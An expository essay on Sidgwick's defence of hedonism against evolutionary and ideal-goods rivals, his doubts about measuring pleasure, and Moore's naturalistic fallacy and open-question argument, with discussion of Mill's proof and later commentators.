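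Many keen pleasures also do nothing to preserve life, and Sidgwick thought evolutionary principles could easily explain this. As long as something else keeps people alive, their nervous systems can develop an intense capacity for pleasures that don't help them survive. People of leisure get their food, clothing and shelter through private property, and can spend their days on music or conversation. Sidgwick knew of no evidence that a cultivated man with keen and varied pleasures lives longer than a man whose dull routine is broken only by rest and mild amusement. If both live to seventy, we cannot use survival to judge which of them had the better life.

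Even if pleasure and pain matched a creature's needs perfectly, Spencer's argument would show at most which activities feel pleasant and which feel painful, not how much of each the creature will experience. A deer with such feelings could still spend a hard winter hungry, injured and afraid. Its pains would be useful, since hunger makes it look for food and fear makes it run, but its life might contain more pain than pleasure.

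Evolutionists applied similar reasoning to moral feelings. Tribes whose members had feelings that helped to preserve the tribe would tend to defeat other tribes, so these feelings would spread. Sidgwick observes in his 1876 essay that Darwin himself saw a difficulty, because the bravest men, who risk their lives for others, would on average die in larger numbers and might leave no children. Spencer filled the gap by supposing that people pass on acquired likings and aversions to their descendants, a kind of inheritance that biologists have since largely rejected. Sidgwick found the combined account highly plausible as history, but he could not use it to decide what to do when a moral feeling conflicts with a calculation of what will make people happiest. The account supports trusting the feeling, because it embodies ages of experience, but it also supports trusting conscious calculation,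 because that is the latest stage of the same development.

### More life instead of longer life

An evolutionist might reply that the quantity of life matters, not only its continuation. Spencer included the increase of life in his account, and Sidgwick considers several things this could mean.

If "more life" means more intense consciousness, then more life is not always more pleasant. We can be even surer that we feel intense pains than that we feel intense pleasures, and a hard struggle with an uncertain outcome can be extremely exciting without being distinctly pleasant or unpleasant.

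If it means a varied life that exercises all our powers, Sidgwick agrees that people lose happiness when they let some of their faculties wither. But a person can use his brain a lot and his legs a little, or the other way round, without becoming ill. We often enjoy an activity more as we concentrate on it, until it tires us or becomes routine. Too much sameness makes us languid and too much variety makes our feelings shallow, but the best balance differs from person to person, and people have to find it by experience.

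Finally, "more life" could mean giving in to spontaneous impulses, on the theory that our instincts reflect the past pleasures and pains of ourselves and our ancestors. Sidgwick thinks there is some truth in this, but points out that natural selection favors impulses that preserve the race, which need not please the individual. To find out when instinct is a better guide than calculation, we have to compare the results of following each, which is itself a calculation of pleasures and pains. He concludes that there is "no scientific short-cut" to an individual's happiness.

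### Leslie Stephen and the health of society

Leslie Stephen, the critic and historian of ideas, applied the survival standard to society rather than the individual in *The Science of Ethics* (1882). He saw society as a kind of organism and proposed judging conduct by its effect on that organism's "health" or "efficiency". Sidgwick takes both words to mean a state that tends to preserve society under the conditions it is likely to face. He considers the proposal in its most plausible form, in which general happiness remains the ultimate end and the preservation of society is the practical test of moral rules.

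Sidgwick gives two reasons for rejecting survival as the measure of the good. One is that two societies may be equally likely to last although one is far happier than the other. Aesthetic pleasures do little to keep a society in existence, and much of the more refined part of morality aims to prevent pains that don't threaten the survival of the individual or society. If a school stops its older boys from tormenting the younger ones, the younger boys are much happier, but the nation may be no more likely to survive.

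His other reason is that Stephen's test is no easier to apply. Stephen had claimed that it met the conditions of a scientific criterion, yet he also described the sociology of his day as "a collection of unverified guesses and vague generalisations". Sidgwick agrees, though he says he would have put it less strongly, and he does not see how anyone who believes this can think "social health" much more scientific than "general happiness". The Spectator's review *Mr. Leslie Stephen's "Science of Ethics"* (1882) raised a related objection, that we can judge what is moral better than we can judge what promotes the health of society.

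Measuring the good by a society's development raises similar problems. Spencer thought that as societies develop, their parts become more specialised and more closely coordinated. Sidgwick knows of no proof that this makes people happier, and in the 1876 essay he gives a reason to doubt it. The more a society divides up its work, the narrower and more monotonous each worker's life tends to become, and only individuals feel pleasure and pain. Sociologists also disagreed about the direction of development. The French philosopher Auguste Comte expected advanced societies to need more central regulation, whereas Spencer thought that government should only stop people from interfering with one another and enforce their contracts.

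Stephen's side still has a good answer. A society that collapses cannot make anyone happy, and its future members lose every pleasure they might have had. Because nobody can measure general happiness accurately, it may be wiser to protect what all happiness depends on than to risk it for gains we can only guess at. Sidgwick grants much of this in the 1876 essay, where he says that no other excellence can make up for any defect in a society's capacity to continue. Taken literally, this grants too much, because his own view implies that a society that flourished for a thousand years would be better than one that endured in misery for a thousand and one.

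Even with the concession, the answer supports only putting survival first while it is in danger. Sidgwick accepts that securing survival may have been almost the only function of morality in early communities, where it was hard to live at all. Once a society is reasonably secure, he thinks it unreasonable to keep adding to its security instead of making the life it has secured "more desirable". A legislator choosing between two laws that leave society equally safe would need another standard, and Sidgwick proposes happiness.

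## Why Sidgwick still held that pleasure is the only ultimate good

Sidgwick's argument against survival led him to conclude that the ultimate good is desirable consciousness, but someone can accept this and still deny that pleasure is the only ultimate good. Conscious life includes knowing and choosing as well as feeling, and understanding something might be worth having even when it is painful. So Sidgwick had to say what pleasure is, and then explain why nothing else in conscious life is good as an end.

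### Pleasure as feeling that seems desirable

Spencer defined pleasure by our efforts to keep it, and Bain identified pleasure and pain with "motive power". Sidgwick tests both definitions in the *Methods* chapter *Empirical Hedonism*. He accepts that they can cover a man in a warm bath, who is not striving to do anything but would resist if anyone tried to make him get out. He objects that the strength of the impulse does not match the strength of the pleasure, so measuring pleasure by the impulse would get the amounts wrong. Exciting pleasures move us more than their pleasantness warrants, and we try hard to escape tickling although it hardly hurts.

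Sidgwick also considers treating pleasure as a simple quality, like sweetness, which we notice in different degrees but cannot define. But he uses the word broadly, for every kind of "delight", "enjoyment" or "satisfaction", from eating a good dinner to following a proof. He can find no quality that all these feelings share except that the person having them takes them to be desirable. So he defines pleasure as a feeling that an intelligent being, while having it, "at least implicitly" apprehends as desirable, or as preferable when comparing it with another. The person must judge it merely as a feeling, apart from its causes and effects.

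The philosophers Roger Crisp and Thomas Hurka suspect that Sidgwick really thought of pleasure as a simple feeling. Shaver replies that Sidgwick explicitly rejected the comparison with sweetness, and that his definition explains why pain counts against pleasure, which the simple view does not. Two simple feelings can merely differ, as the tastes of coffee and apples do, without either cancelling the other. On Sidgwick's definition, pleasure and pain are opposites because one seems worth having and the other seems worth getting rid of.

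On this definition, nobody can overrule a person about how pleasant a present feeling is. But some people call one pleasure nobler than another while admitting that it is less pleasant, so they seem to prefer the less preferable feeling. Sidgwick answers this puzzle by arguing that other people can also judge nobility, so it cannot belong to the private feeling. If a woman ranks the pleasure of reading Homer above the greater pleasure of gossip, she prefers something about the reading or the state of mind it requires.

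Sidgwick's definition of pleasure answers Green and Bradley's charge of tautology only if pleasure is feeling that *seems* desirable. Shaver shows that Sidgwick kept slipping from this to feeling that *is* desirable. In the first edition he defines pleasure as feeling that he judges to be preferable, but soon afterwards writes of feeling that is preferable. In his reply to Green he quotes both versions as if they were equivalent. Even in the final edition he says that hedonism has "chiefly a negative significance", since it only rules out other goods. But if pleasure is feeling that seems desirable, hedonism also makes the positive claim that such feeling really is desirable.

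According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Herbert Bradley's Moral and Political Philosophy*, readers for much of the twentieth century thought the attack on hedonism was about the best part of Bradley's *Ethical Studies* (1876). Sidgwick reviewed the book in *Mind*, the two men exchanged replies, and Bradley then published a pamphlet against him in 1877 (Vincent 2000, *Idealism and hedonism*). Sidgwick never answered the pamphlet, though he changed some passages in his second edition with Bradley's objections in mind. Sidgwick did use the careless wording, but Bradley was not entirely fair to him. Shaver points out that Bradley quoted five of Sidgwick's statements about pleasure, only one of which had the careful wording, and passed over two others that had it.

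Shaver thinks the careful definition gives hedonists an argument, because how things appear is some evidence of how they are. If warmth on a cold day seems worth having for itself, we have reason to believe it is, unless we find that the appearance is illusory. This supports the claim that pleasure is *a* good, but it does not show that pleasure is the only one, because truth and freedom also seem to many people worth having for themselves.

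### Truth that hurts and freedom in poverty

Sidgwick takes that rival view seriously in the chapter *Ultimate Good*. Its supporters hold that knowing the truth, contemplating beauty, and acting freely or virtuously have value beyond any pleasure they give. He later calls these "ideal goods".

Sidgwick begins by asking what value knowledge has when considered only as something that happens in a mind. Suppose a woman has just understood why the planets move in ellipses. Sidgwick sets aside the pleasure she feels, and also the truth of her belief, since that depends on the planets and not only on her. He finds the passing thought that remains "quite neutral in respect of desirability". He says the same of an act of will, apart from the feelings that go with it, its consequences, and its relation to any ideal.

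Yet people do sometimes prefer knowledge to comfort. Sidgwick imagines a man who would rather know the truth than half rely on generally accepted fictions, even though he recognises that the truth may be more painful and expects no later benefit from it. Sidgwick thinks this man prefers a relation between his mind and something that is what it is whether he knows it or not, rather than the *experience* of knowing. He then supposes that the man later learns that what he took for the truth was false. The man would think his preference had been mistaken. If he had merely been choosing between two experiences, the discovery could not make his choice less reasonable, because he would already have had the experience he chose.

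Sidgwick's other case is a man who prefers freedom and poverty to a life of luxurious servitude. He need not expect the pleasant thought of being free to outweigh all the comforts he gives up, because he has a strong aversion to the relation between his will and another's that we call slavery. If he were later convinced that freedom is an illusion and that we are all slaves of circumstance, here too he would think he had chosen badly. Sidgwick adds that someone who gives up happiness for virtue or beauty relies on the belief that his ideal is to some extent valid for all minds, and most of us would say he chose wrongly if his ideal was mistaken.

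These cases are good evidence of what people care about, and they count against any hedonist who claims that the lover of truth secretly wants the pleasure of knowing. But they do not show that the lover of truth is wrong to care about it, and they may even help the rival view by making clear what it values. Sidgwick recognises this, and allows that someone could use "conscious life" in a wide sense that includes a person's relations to truth, beauty and other wills. Benevolence would then require us to promote those ideal goods as well as happiness. Sidgwick needs further arguments to exclude them.

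### Two arguments for hedonism

One of Sidgwick's arguments appeals to the reader's own judgment after reflection. He reports that when he separates relations such as knowing the truth or contemplating beauty from the consciousness that accompanies and results from them, they no longer seem to him desirable in themselves, any more than material objects do apart from conscious beings. He admits that we have preferences for such things, but he thinks that when we "sit down in a cool hour", in Butler's phrase, we can justify the importance we attach to them only by showing that they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings.

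Sidgwick says this is how things seem "to me at least", and other people who reflect may disagree. He also puts the question in a way that favours his answer, because he judges the conscious event separately from the relation between the mind and the planets that makes it true. Nobody who values knowledge thinks that this relation is worth having without any awareness. The woman values *being aware* of how the planets move, which needs both the consciousness and the truth. Finding neither desirable alone does not show that the two together are worth no more than the pleasure they bring. Moore later developed this objection.

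Sidgwick's other argument rests on a comparison of people's ordinary judgments. He claims that people ordinarily praise ideal goods roughly in proportion to the happiness these goods produce. He thinks this is obvious for beauty. He also calls it paradoxical to maintain that people would still want any degree of freedom, or any form of social order, if they were certain that it did nothing to promote the general happiness.

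Knowledge is a harder case, since people respect scholars whose work has no visible use. Sidgwick answers that knowledge that long seemed useless has often proved useful, and that a discovery in one field can unexpectedly help another. Even useless inquiry gives the inquirer innocent pleasure and maintains habits of mind that are likely to produce useful knowledge elsewhere. People start to complain of wasted effort when a study seems to lack nearly all of these benefits. When they seriously dispute whether a kind of research is legitimate, as in the controversy over experiments on live animals, both sides generally argue about its effects on happiness.

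Sidgwick says that in rare cases people have cultivated virtue to the point of fanaticism and neglected other conditions of happiness. He expects us to agree that in such cases the general happiness should decide how far to cultivate it. Virtue looks like an exception to this standard because people constantly encourage it in one another and hardly ask whether they could overdo it.

Sidgwick admits that this argument "cannot be made completely cogent", because several cultivated people do judge knowledge, art and virtue to be ends independently of pleasure. We should also expect the pattern he describes if knowledge and happiness were both good. People would then praise a discovery that cures a disease more than a useless one, because it adds happiness as well as knowledge. People who complain that effort was wasted on useless knowledge think the effort would do more good elsewhere, but they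 can still think the knowledge has some value. Sidgwick's evidence therefore fits both hedonism and the view that happiness is one important good among several.

### Why people resist hedonism

Many people are averse to the claim that happiness, understood as a sum of pleasures, is the only ultimate end. This would be odd if common sense really ranked goods by the pleasure they produce. Sidgwick offers four explanations for the aversion.

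The word "pleasure" misleads people because it suggests the coarser and more common enjoyments. Even writers who try to use it for all desirable feeling find it hard to forget these associations. Many pleasures also lead to greater pains or prevent better pleasures, so we hesitate to count them as part of the ultimate good even when we are supposed to consider them apart from their effects.

People may also notice that those whose desire for pleasure crowds out their other desires tend to get less of it, which Sidgwick calls the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism". His best example is a competitive game. Before it starts, an ordinary player doesn't care about winning and only wants the excitement of the contest. But he can't get the full excitement unless he comes to care about winning, at least for a while. Playing stirs up this desire, and by the end victory delights him. Similarly, a bored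 man who takes up scientific work just to have an occupation may find it irksome at first, and enjoy it only once he wants to reach the result. Artists, too, seem to get the pleasures of creation only when they aren't thinking about them.

Sidgwick thinks the paradox hardly applies to passive pleasures of the senses, and a glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasures of eating does not lose his appetite. Sidgwick also rejects Butler's stronger doctrine that pleasure consists in satisfying desires for other things, since a pleasant smell may delight someone who wanted nothing beforehand. Where the paradox does apply, it concerns what we should have in mind when we act, so a hedonist can consistently advise the player to try to win.

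People also resist the view because they hear "happiness is the only good" as advice to pursue their own happiness and neglect everyone else's. That offends their sympathy and, Sidgwick thinks, their reason, by which they recognise that another person's equal happiness must be equally desirable. One person's happiness is also a small, brief and insecure aim, whereas the happiness of countless present and future beings "satisfies our imagination by its vastness".

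Lastly, even someone who wants everyone to be happy will often achieve more by aiming at something else. People work more effectively toward limited ends, and a full and happy life seems to need interests besides the happiness of others. Sidgwick therefore approves of pursuing truth, beauty, freedom and virtue for their own sakes, but calls this rational only "indirectly and secondarily". When these aims conflict, or one of them starts to dominate someone's life, he thinks we should decide how far to pursue each by how much it adds to happiness.

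If these explanations are right, people would resist hedonism even if it were true, so their resistance is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. But the explanations do not show that hedonism is true. The benefits of pursuing truth for its own sake make that motive useful, but truth may also be worth having for itself. Some of the explanations also do not fit the man who knowingly accepts a painful truth, since he has not misunderstood the word "pleasure" and is not reacting to a demand that he be selfish.

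Sidgwick also considers an objection about self-sacrifice. If reason requires an individual to give up his happiness for the greater happiness of others, his own ultimate end seems to be obedience to reason, while the ultimate end for the universe is happiness. Sidgwick grants that this is substantially true but sees no inconsistency in it. A single being alone in the universe could reasonably aim only at its own happiness, and so could all sentient beings if they were able to act as one. But an individual living among others like him can put their good before his own.

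Sidgwick also argues from the good of one person to the good of many. Greek writers sometimes judged a heroic and painful death good *for the hero*. Sidgwick puts this down partly to confusion between what it is reasonable to want for oneself alone and what it is reasonable to want from a wider point of view. Once Butler and his followers had separated self-love from conscience, they took a person's own good to be that person's happiness, and often did not notice that it could be anything else. From this Sidgwick concludes that the good of any number of similar beings cannot be essentially different in kind. That step is reasonable, but his opponents dispute the premise that a person's own good is happiness. The moralists' agreement is weak evidence for that premise if they overlooked the alternatives.

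### The challenge to find another common standard

Sidgwick ends by challenging anyone still unconvinced to explain how we should choose between goods, as we regularly must. A city may have to decide whether to pay for a laboratory or a concert hall, and a scientist whether an experiment is worth the pain it will cause. Sidgwick says that a rival account must include principles for comparing truth, beauty and freedom with one another, and a common standard for comparing them all with happiness, unless its supporters hold that happiness is worth nothing. He has "failed to find" any systematic answer that deserves serious consideration and is "unable to construct" one, so he concludes that universal happiness is the ultimate good.

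The challenge is serious for anyone who lists several goods without saying how to weigh them, but it does not prove hedonism. A theory can be easier to apply because it leaves something out, just as a judge who considered only the price of each painting would find it easy to award a prize. If several things are good in themselves, some choices between them may have no systematic answer, and people will have to weigh them case by case. The challenge also assumes that happiness meets the standard Sidgwick sets for its rivals, and he spent much of an earlier part of the *Methods* discussing reasons to doubt this.

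### Can pleasures be added up?

To make happiness as great as possible, we have to assume that pleasures and pains are *commensurable*, which for Sidgwick means that they stand in definite ratios of quantity. This lets us balance intensity against duration. If music is twice as pleasant as a walk, minute for minute, an hour of music is worth two hours of walking. Pain counts as a negative quantity, so the scale needs a zero, a neutral feeling at which pain passes into pleasure. To find a person's total happiness, we multiply the intensity of each feeling by how long it lasts, then add the pleasures and subtract the pains.

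Green thought there was no such total. At first he argued that we cannot add pleasant feelings, apparently because one has always ended by the time another starts. Sidgwick replies that the same is true of hours and days, which we still add. Green later conceded that we can add pleasures in thought, and denied only that we can add them in enjoyment. Sidgwick thinks this concession is all a hedonist needs, since nobody expected to enjoy a lifetime's happiness all at once.

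Green, in *Prolegomena to Ethics*, also argues that if people desire only pleasure, they cannot desire a sum of pleasures, because a sum is not itself a pleasure that anyone could feel or imagine. This is a problem for psychological hedonists, but not for Sidgwick, who denies that people desire only pleasure. Green adds that each enjoyment passes and brings us no nearer to the good, whereas a man who works for his family's welfare has an object that lasts and may outlast him. Sidgwick answers that an end can be something we achieve in successive parts, rather than a destination we finally reach, provided that we can get more or less of it by acting one way or another.

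Sidgwick replies similarly to Green's claim that we cannot conceive of pleasure apart from its conditions. A tragedy and a farce fill the mind with very different thoughts, and nobody can have the pleasure of either without those thoughts. Sidgwick can still decide confidently which of the two will please him more.

### Sidgwick's doubts about measurement

So it makes sense to speak of a sum of pleasures, but we still have to estimate it. In the preface to his second edition, Sidgwick says that he had exposed the difficulties of the hedonistic method as openly as he had criticised ordinary morality, and his chapter on the subject supports this.

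Sidgwick finds his own comparisons of pleasures vague. At a good dinner, he can sometimes tell whether one dish or wine gives him more pleasure than another, but very often he cannot. He has more trouble with pleasures that differ in kind, such as those of work and rest, or of understanding something and helping someone. His judgment wavers, and in most cases he cannot decide with confidence. Saying how much pain exactly balances a given pleasure is perhaps hardest of all.

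His judgments also change. A person comparing two pleasures can usually feel only one of them at the time, and has to remember or imagine the other. Sidgwick finds it much easier to recall the anxious wait before a bout of sea-sickness than the nausea, although he knows that he judged the nausea far worse at the time. People overrate food when they are hungry and underrate it when they are full. In danger we long for quiet and forget that it is dull, and when we are safe and bored we remember danger as almost pure excitement. We cannot fix this by waiting until we are calm, because a calm person is likely to undervalue pleasures that depend on eagerness or enthusiasm.

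Sidgwick is less worried that examining a pleasure destroys it. He agrees that we destroy very intense pleasures if we try to measure them as we feel them, but thinks we can usually wait for a quieter moment and look back.

Other people's experience helps only a little in comparing pleasures. Plato argued that the philosopher has tried both intellectual and bodily pleasures and prefers the intellectual ones, so the sensualist should accept his judgment. Sidgwick points out that the philosopher may have a weak capacity for bodily pleasure, and the sensualist a weak capacity for philosophy. An old man who warns a young one that some pleasure is not worth its drawbacks may no longer remember how intense it was, if he ever felt it. Some pleasures also require a person to change first, so nobody can try the joys of religious devotion before deciding whether they are worth a conversion.

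The deepest doubt is whether each pleasure has a definite amount. A pleasure exists only while someone feels it, and we generally compare it with others only in imagination. So Sidgwick holds that experience cannot positively verify that one feeling really was twice as pleasant as another. He keeps the assumption of definite amounts because reflection on experience irresistibly suggests it and nothing in experience contradicts it. To estimate the amounts, he recommends making many comparisons in different moods and averaging them, which he expects to yield only "a rough approximation to the supposed truth". Averaging removes errors that point in different directions but not a bias present in every mood, and Sidgwick suspects that we always have some such bias.

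### What is left of pleasure as a measure

If every feeling has a definite amount of pleasantness, these doubts about measuring it do not undermine the claim that the good consists in pleasure, but they do limit how we can use the claim. Suppose we can say only that an hour of music is worth between one and a half and three hours of walking. We can then prefer the music to a one-hour walk, and a four-hour walk to the music, but we cannot choose between the music and a two-hour walk. Comparing pleasures would still settle easy cases, such as whether to treat a toothache or stop a flogging. This is close to what Sidgwick did. He continued to compare pleasures and rely on the results, while wishing for another method to check and supplement them.

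The problem is more serious if feelings have no definite amounts. There might then be no fact about whether a quiet life contains more happiness than an adventurous one, and "the greatest happiness" would not always identify one option. A utilitarian must also compare different people's feelings, but Sidgwick's definition makes each person the final judge of their own, so nobody can judge between them.

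Either way, the demand for a common standard gives hedonism less support. Hedonism offers a single standard in principle, but a hedonist facing a hard choice between excitement and rest has to rely on a wavering judgment of which is preferable. People who believe in several ultimate goods must rely on a similar judgment to weigh knowledge against pain. Sidgwick can still say that he is estimating amounts of one thing, whereas they are comparing different things. To count this as an advantage, he needs the assumption about definite amounts, which he could not verify.

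## Moore's argument that "good" cannot be defined

Sidgwick had to argue for hedonism at length because he did not think the meaning of "good" settled the matter. Moore believed that most other moralists had avoided arguing for their answer by building it into a definition. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) traces most disagreements in philosophy to people trying to answer a question before they have found out exactly what it is. In ethics, he says, they confuse what ought to exist for its own sake with what we ought to do. He thinks we cannot prove from anything else that something ought to exist for its own sake. We can only make sure that we are considering the right question, and he thinks anyone who starts by defining "good" has already changed it.

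### Yellow and good

Moore uses "definition" to mean the analysis of a complex thing into its parts, not a dictionary entry. We can analyse a horse this way, but not something that has no parts. Moore's example of something without parts, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia*, is the colour yellow. A physicist can describe the light-vibrations that make a normal eye see yellow, but they are not what we mean by "yellow", and nobody would have discovered them if people had not already noticed that colours look different.

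Moore thinks goodness is simple in the same way. All good things may share some other property, just as all yellow things produce a certain kind of vibration, and he says that ethics aims to discover such properties. The *naturalistic fallacy* is his name for the mistake of thinking that identifying one of these properties tells us what goodness itself is. Pleasure can be good without being what "good" means, just as an orange can be yellow and sweet without yellowness being sweetness.

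The name "naturalistic fallacy" has caused some confusion. Moore thought that defining pleasure as the sensation of red would be the same kind of mistake. He called the mistake "naturalistic" only when it concerned good, because he held that good, unlike pleasure, is not a natural object. He also attributed it to philosophers who defined good by some reality beyond the senses, though they were not naturalists. By the 1960s many philosophers were using the phrase for the different mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, finds a few passages in which Moore seems to have such an inference in mind, but *Principia* is nearly always about what goodness is.

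### Why a definition cannot settle a dispute

Suppose one philosopher says that "good" means pleasant and another says that it means desired. The second tries to refute the first by showing that people desire other things besides pleasure. Moore points out that this is only a psychological claim, which the first philosopher can accept without changing his mind about what is good. Moore compares them to two men who define a triangle, one as a circle and the other as a straight line. The second man proves that a straight line is not a circle, which is true but doesn't show which of them is wrong about triangles.

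The two philosophers might instead be disagreeing about how most people use the word "good". Moore finds this question interesting but thinks it gives us no reason to act. Moralists want to persuade us to live in a certain way, and it would be absurd to tell someone to do something because people generally call it "good".

### The open-question argument

Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, separates this kind of reasoning, which Moore developed from Sidgwick's point about tautology, from an argument later in the chapter that seems to be Moore's own. Philosophers now call it the open-question argument. Pigden's reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

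1. For any natural or metaphysical property X, "Are X things good?" is an open question, meaning that understanding the words is not enough to answer it.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any expression for a natural or metaphysical property.
4. The meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
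5. So goodness is not identical with any natural or metaphysical property.

Moore states only the first premise openly. Sinclair explains that in *Principia* Moore treated the meaning of a word as the thing it refers to, so he took a conclusion about the word "good" to be a conclusion about goodness too. To show that goodness is also simple, Moore adds that "good" must otherwise stand for something complex or mean nothing. He thinks the open question rules out any complex analysis, and that "good" means something because everyone understands the question "Is this good?"

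Anyone who understands the question "Are bachelors unmarried?" knows the answer, so it is not an open question. "Is pleasure good?" seems to be open. A man who enjoyed laughing at a friend's humiliation can be sure that the experience was pleasant and still wonder whether there was anything good in it, which is a different question from whether it was pleasant.

The same test applies to "more evolved". A biologist might establish that one way of life developed later than another and is more complex, and then ask whether it is better. Even if she expects the answer to be yes, her research has not already answered that question. Bertrand Russell, in a summary of *Principia* that Pigden quotes, adds that if "better" just meant "more evolved", telling someone to prefer the more evolved thing because it is better would give them no reason to prefer it.

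Moore spends the most time on a subtler definition, that to be good is to be something "we desire to desire". This fits many cases better than Hobbes's definition. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't, and a lazy man may not want to exercise but wish he did. In both cases, what he desires to desire looks more like his good than what he desires.

Moore asks whether it is good to desire to desire some particular thing, A. This seems as straightforward a question as whether A is good. But if "good" meant "what we desire to desire", we would really be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and Moore says that we have nothing so complicated in mind. He allows that what we desire to desire may always be good. But we understand what it would mean to doubt this, and he takes that to show that we have two different notions in mind.

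Moore's appeal to complexity is weaker than his appeal to doubt. A woman can wonder whether a man is her second cousin without thinking about anyone's great-grandparents, even though being second cousins means sharing great-grandparents. So a question can have a more complicated meaning than what we think of when we ask it.

### Russell's definition

Moore does not say where the "desire to desire" definition came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Influence on Moore*, it came from Russell, Moore's contemporary at Cambridge, who had tried three ways of defining good by desire. In an 1894 essay for Sidgwick's ethics course, Russell suggested that the good is what will satisfy our desires. On this definition we can want the wrong things, since what we want may disappoint us. In about 1896 he suggested that my good is what I want for its own sake, but then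 I could want something bad only by choosing the wrong means to my ends.

In 1897 Russell read a paper called *Is Ethics a Branch of Empirical Psychology?* to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. He now defined the good as what we desire to desire, which makes bad desires possible again. An addict who longs for a drug but hates the longing has a desire he desires not to have. Russell reluctantly concluded that ethics is a branch of psychology, because we would learn what is good by finding out what people desire to desire. On the last page he wrote a question about how to spell "good", and Moore answered "Good = good". Moore took the society's secrecy so seriously that he worried about mentioning its business on postcards, which would explain why he did not name Russell.

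Pigden argues that Sidgwick's earlier argument could not refute Russell's definition. It works against someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" and then offers "pleasure is good" as a reason to pursue pleasure. Russell wanted to explain why believing that something is good tends to motivate us, not to urge anyone to pursue what they desire to desire, so he could admit that "what we desire to desire is good" is a tautology. Pigden speculates that Moore invented the open-question argument to deal with Russell. The relevant section was not in Moore's 1898 draft, and the book came out in 1903. But Russell gave his paper before Moore wrote the draft, so Moore would have had to miss the problem at first and notice it later. The philosopher David Lewis revived a version of Russell's definition in 1989.

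### Mill's proof

Moore's main example of the naturalistic fallacy is Mill's argument for the principle of utility. Mill says that claims about ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, but he thinks he can offer evidence. He says the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, he says, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Since each person desires their own happiness, he concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. To show that happiness is the *only* good, Mill then has to argue that people desire nothing else as an end.

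In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia*, Moore calls the first step a "naïve and artless" use of the fallacy. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what *ought* to be desired, just as "detestable" means what ought to be detested. If people want something, it follows that they can want it, but not that they ought to. If "desirable" meant "desired", there could be no bad desires, yet Mill writes of a "better and nobler object of desire". Mill would also, on that reading, be telling us only that we desire happiness because we desire it. Sidgwick had noticed the two senses of "desirable" in Mill, and said in a footnote that he had thought it unnecessary to discuss the confusion.

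Moore also attacks the claim that people desire only pleasure. When a man wants a glass of port, the thought of drinking it may please him, and this present pleasure may help to cause his desire, but he wants the port itself. Moore thinks Mill's followers confuse a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure. He also argues that if the man wanted only pleasure, his desire might as easily lead him to drink wormwood, which is bitter. This argument is weak, because a man who wanted only pleasure would still choose the port if he believed it would please him more. Moore's stronger point is that we often pursue something without expecting any pleasure from it.

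Mill admitted that people sometimes want virtue or money for its own sake, but said they then want it as a *part* of happiness. Moore replied that Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and that coins cannot be part of a feeling. Mill could answer that he meant the enjoyment of having money, but then a miser would want that enjoyment for its own sake and not the money, contrary to what Mill had admitted.

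Many of Mill's defenders focus on his word "evidence" and argue that he was not defining "desirable". Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, combines their suggestions into one argument. Whatever we desire appears good to us in some way and, as in the argument Shaver found for hedonists in Sidgwick's definition of pleasure, this appearance is some evidence that it is good. So the fact that we desire happiness for its own sake is some evidence that it is desirable for its own sake. This argument does not commit the naturalistic fallacy.

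Orsi recognises difficulties with this reading. If desire is like perception, the natural comparison is with inferring that something is probably red because it looks red, but Mill wrote about things being visible. Orsi suggests that Mill was moving from what we see to what is really there to be seen. The argument also cannot support Mill's claim that desire is the *only* evidence of what is desirable. If nobody minded destroying trees for fun, there might still be other reasons to think it undesirable.

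Mill also wrote that to think of something as desirable and to think of it as pleasant are "one and the same thing", except when we want it for its consequences. Orsi uses this sentence to show that Mill thought what we desire appears good to us. But Moore quotes the same sentence as one of Mill's two basic principles, and understandably took it for a definition. The defence therefore gives Mill a better argument that happiness is *a* good, but it does not show that he always avoided the mistake Moore saw in him.

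### What the argument leaves standing

Moore thought hedonism could be true even though "good" does not mean "pleasant". In the section of *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* about Bentham, he says that the greatest happiness may be the proper end of human action "all the same", but he objects to Bentham's reasons for thinking so. Bentham seems to use "right" to mean "conducive to the general happiness". If so, his claim that the greatest happiness is the right end of action means only that the general happiness is the end conducive to the general happiness.

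A utilitarian can avoid the problem by reordering the steps. He can first argue that happiness is the only ultimate good, then define right actions as those that produce the most good, and conclude that right actions are those that produce the most happiness. The claim that happiness is the only good would then rest on an argument, as it does in Sidgwick.

The open-question argument, if it works, refutes the claim that "good" means "pleasant", but not the claim that pleasure is the only constituent of the good or a reliable criterion of it. The same is true of survival and satisfied desire. Like Sidgwick, Moore thinks that hedonists need "good" and "pleasant" to differ in meaning, or their principle would be a tautology. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concludes that Moore exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists but did not disprove naturalism. These naturalists want their principle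 to be safe from challenge because it is true by definition, but also to tell people how to live.

Moore thought that believing "good" can be defined also did practical harm. People convinced that it has a definition will look for a single property that all good things share, and will tend to treat anyone who disagrees as confused about a word. He thought people would search more widely before settling on a principle if they believed that anything might turn out to be good. This seems a fair warning about dogmatism, but it does not show that they will find more than one good.

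### Does Moore assume what he sets out to prove?

William Frankena, in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), objected that Moore begs the question. A philosopher who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks that "pleasure is good" is true by definition. Moore's first premise is that it is not, so he assumes what he needs to prove.

Whether Moore's argument begs the question, as Frankena claims, depends on what makes a question "open". Sinclair points out that if "open" means "not settled by the meanings of the words", Frankena has a strong case, because we cannot know that the question is open unless we already know that the definition is wrong. If it means "not immediately obvious to someone who thinks about the words", the argument no longer begs the question, but a definition could be correct without being obvious. Sinclair prefers to call a question open if we can easily imagine what it would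 be like to dispute the answer. We can easily imagine people disputing whether pleasure is good, which gives us some reason to think that "pleasure" and "good" differ in meaning, but our sense of a difference could still be an illusion.

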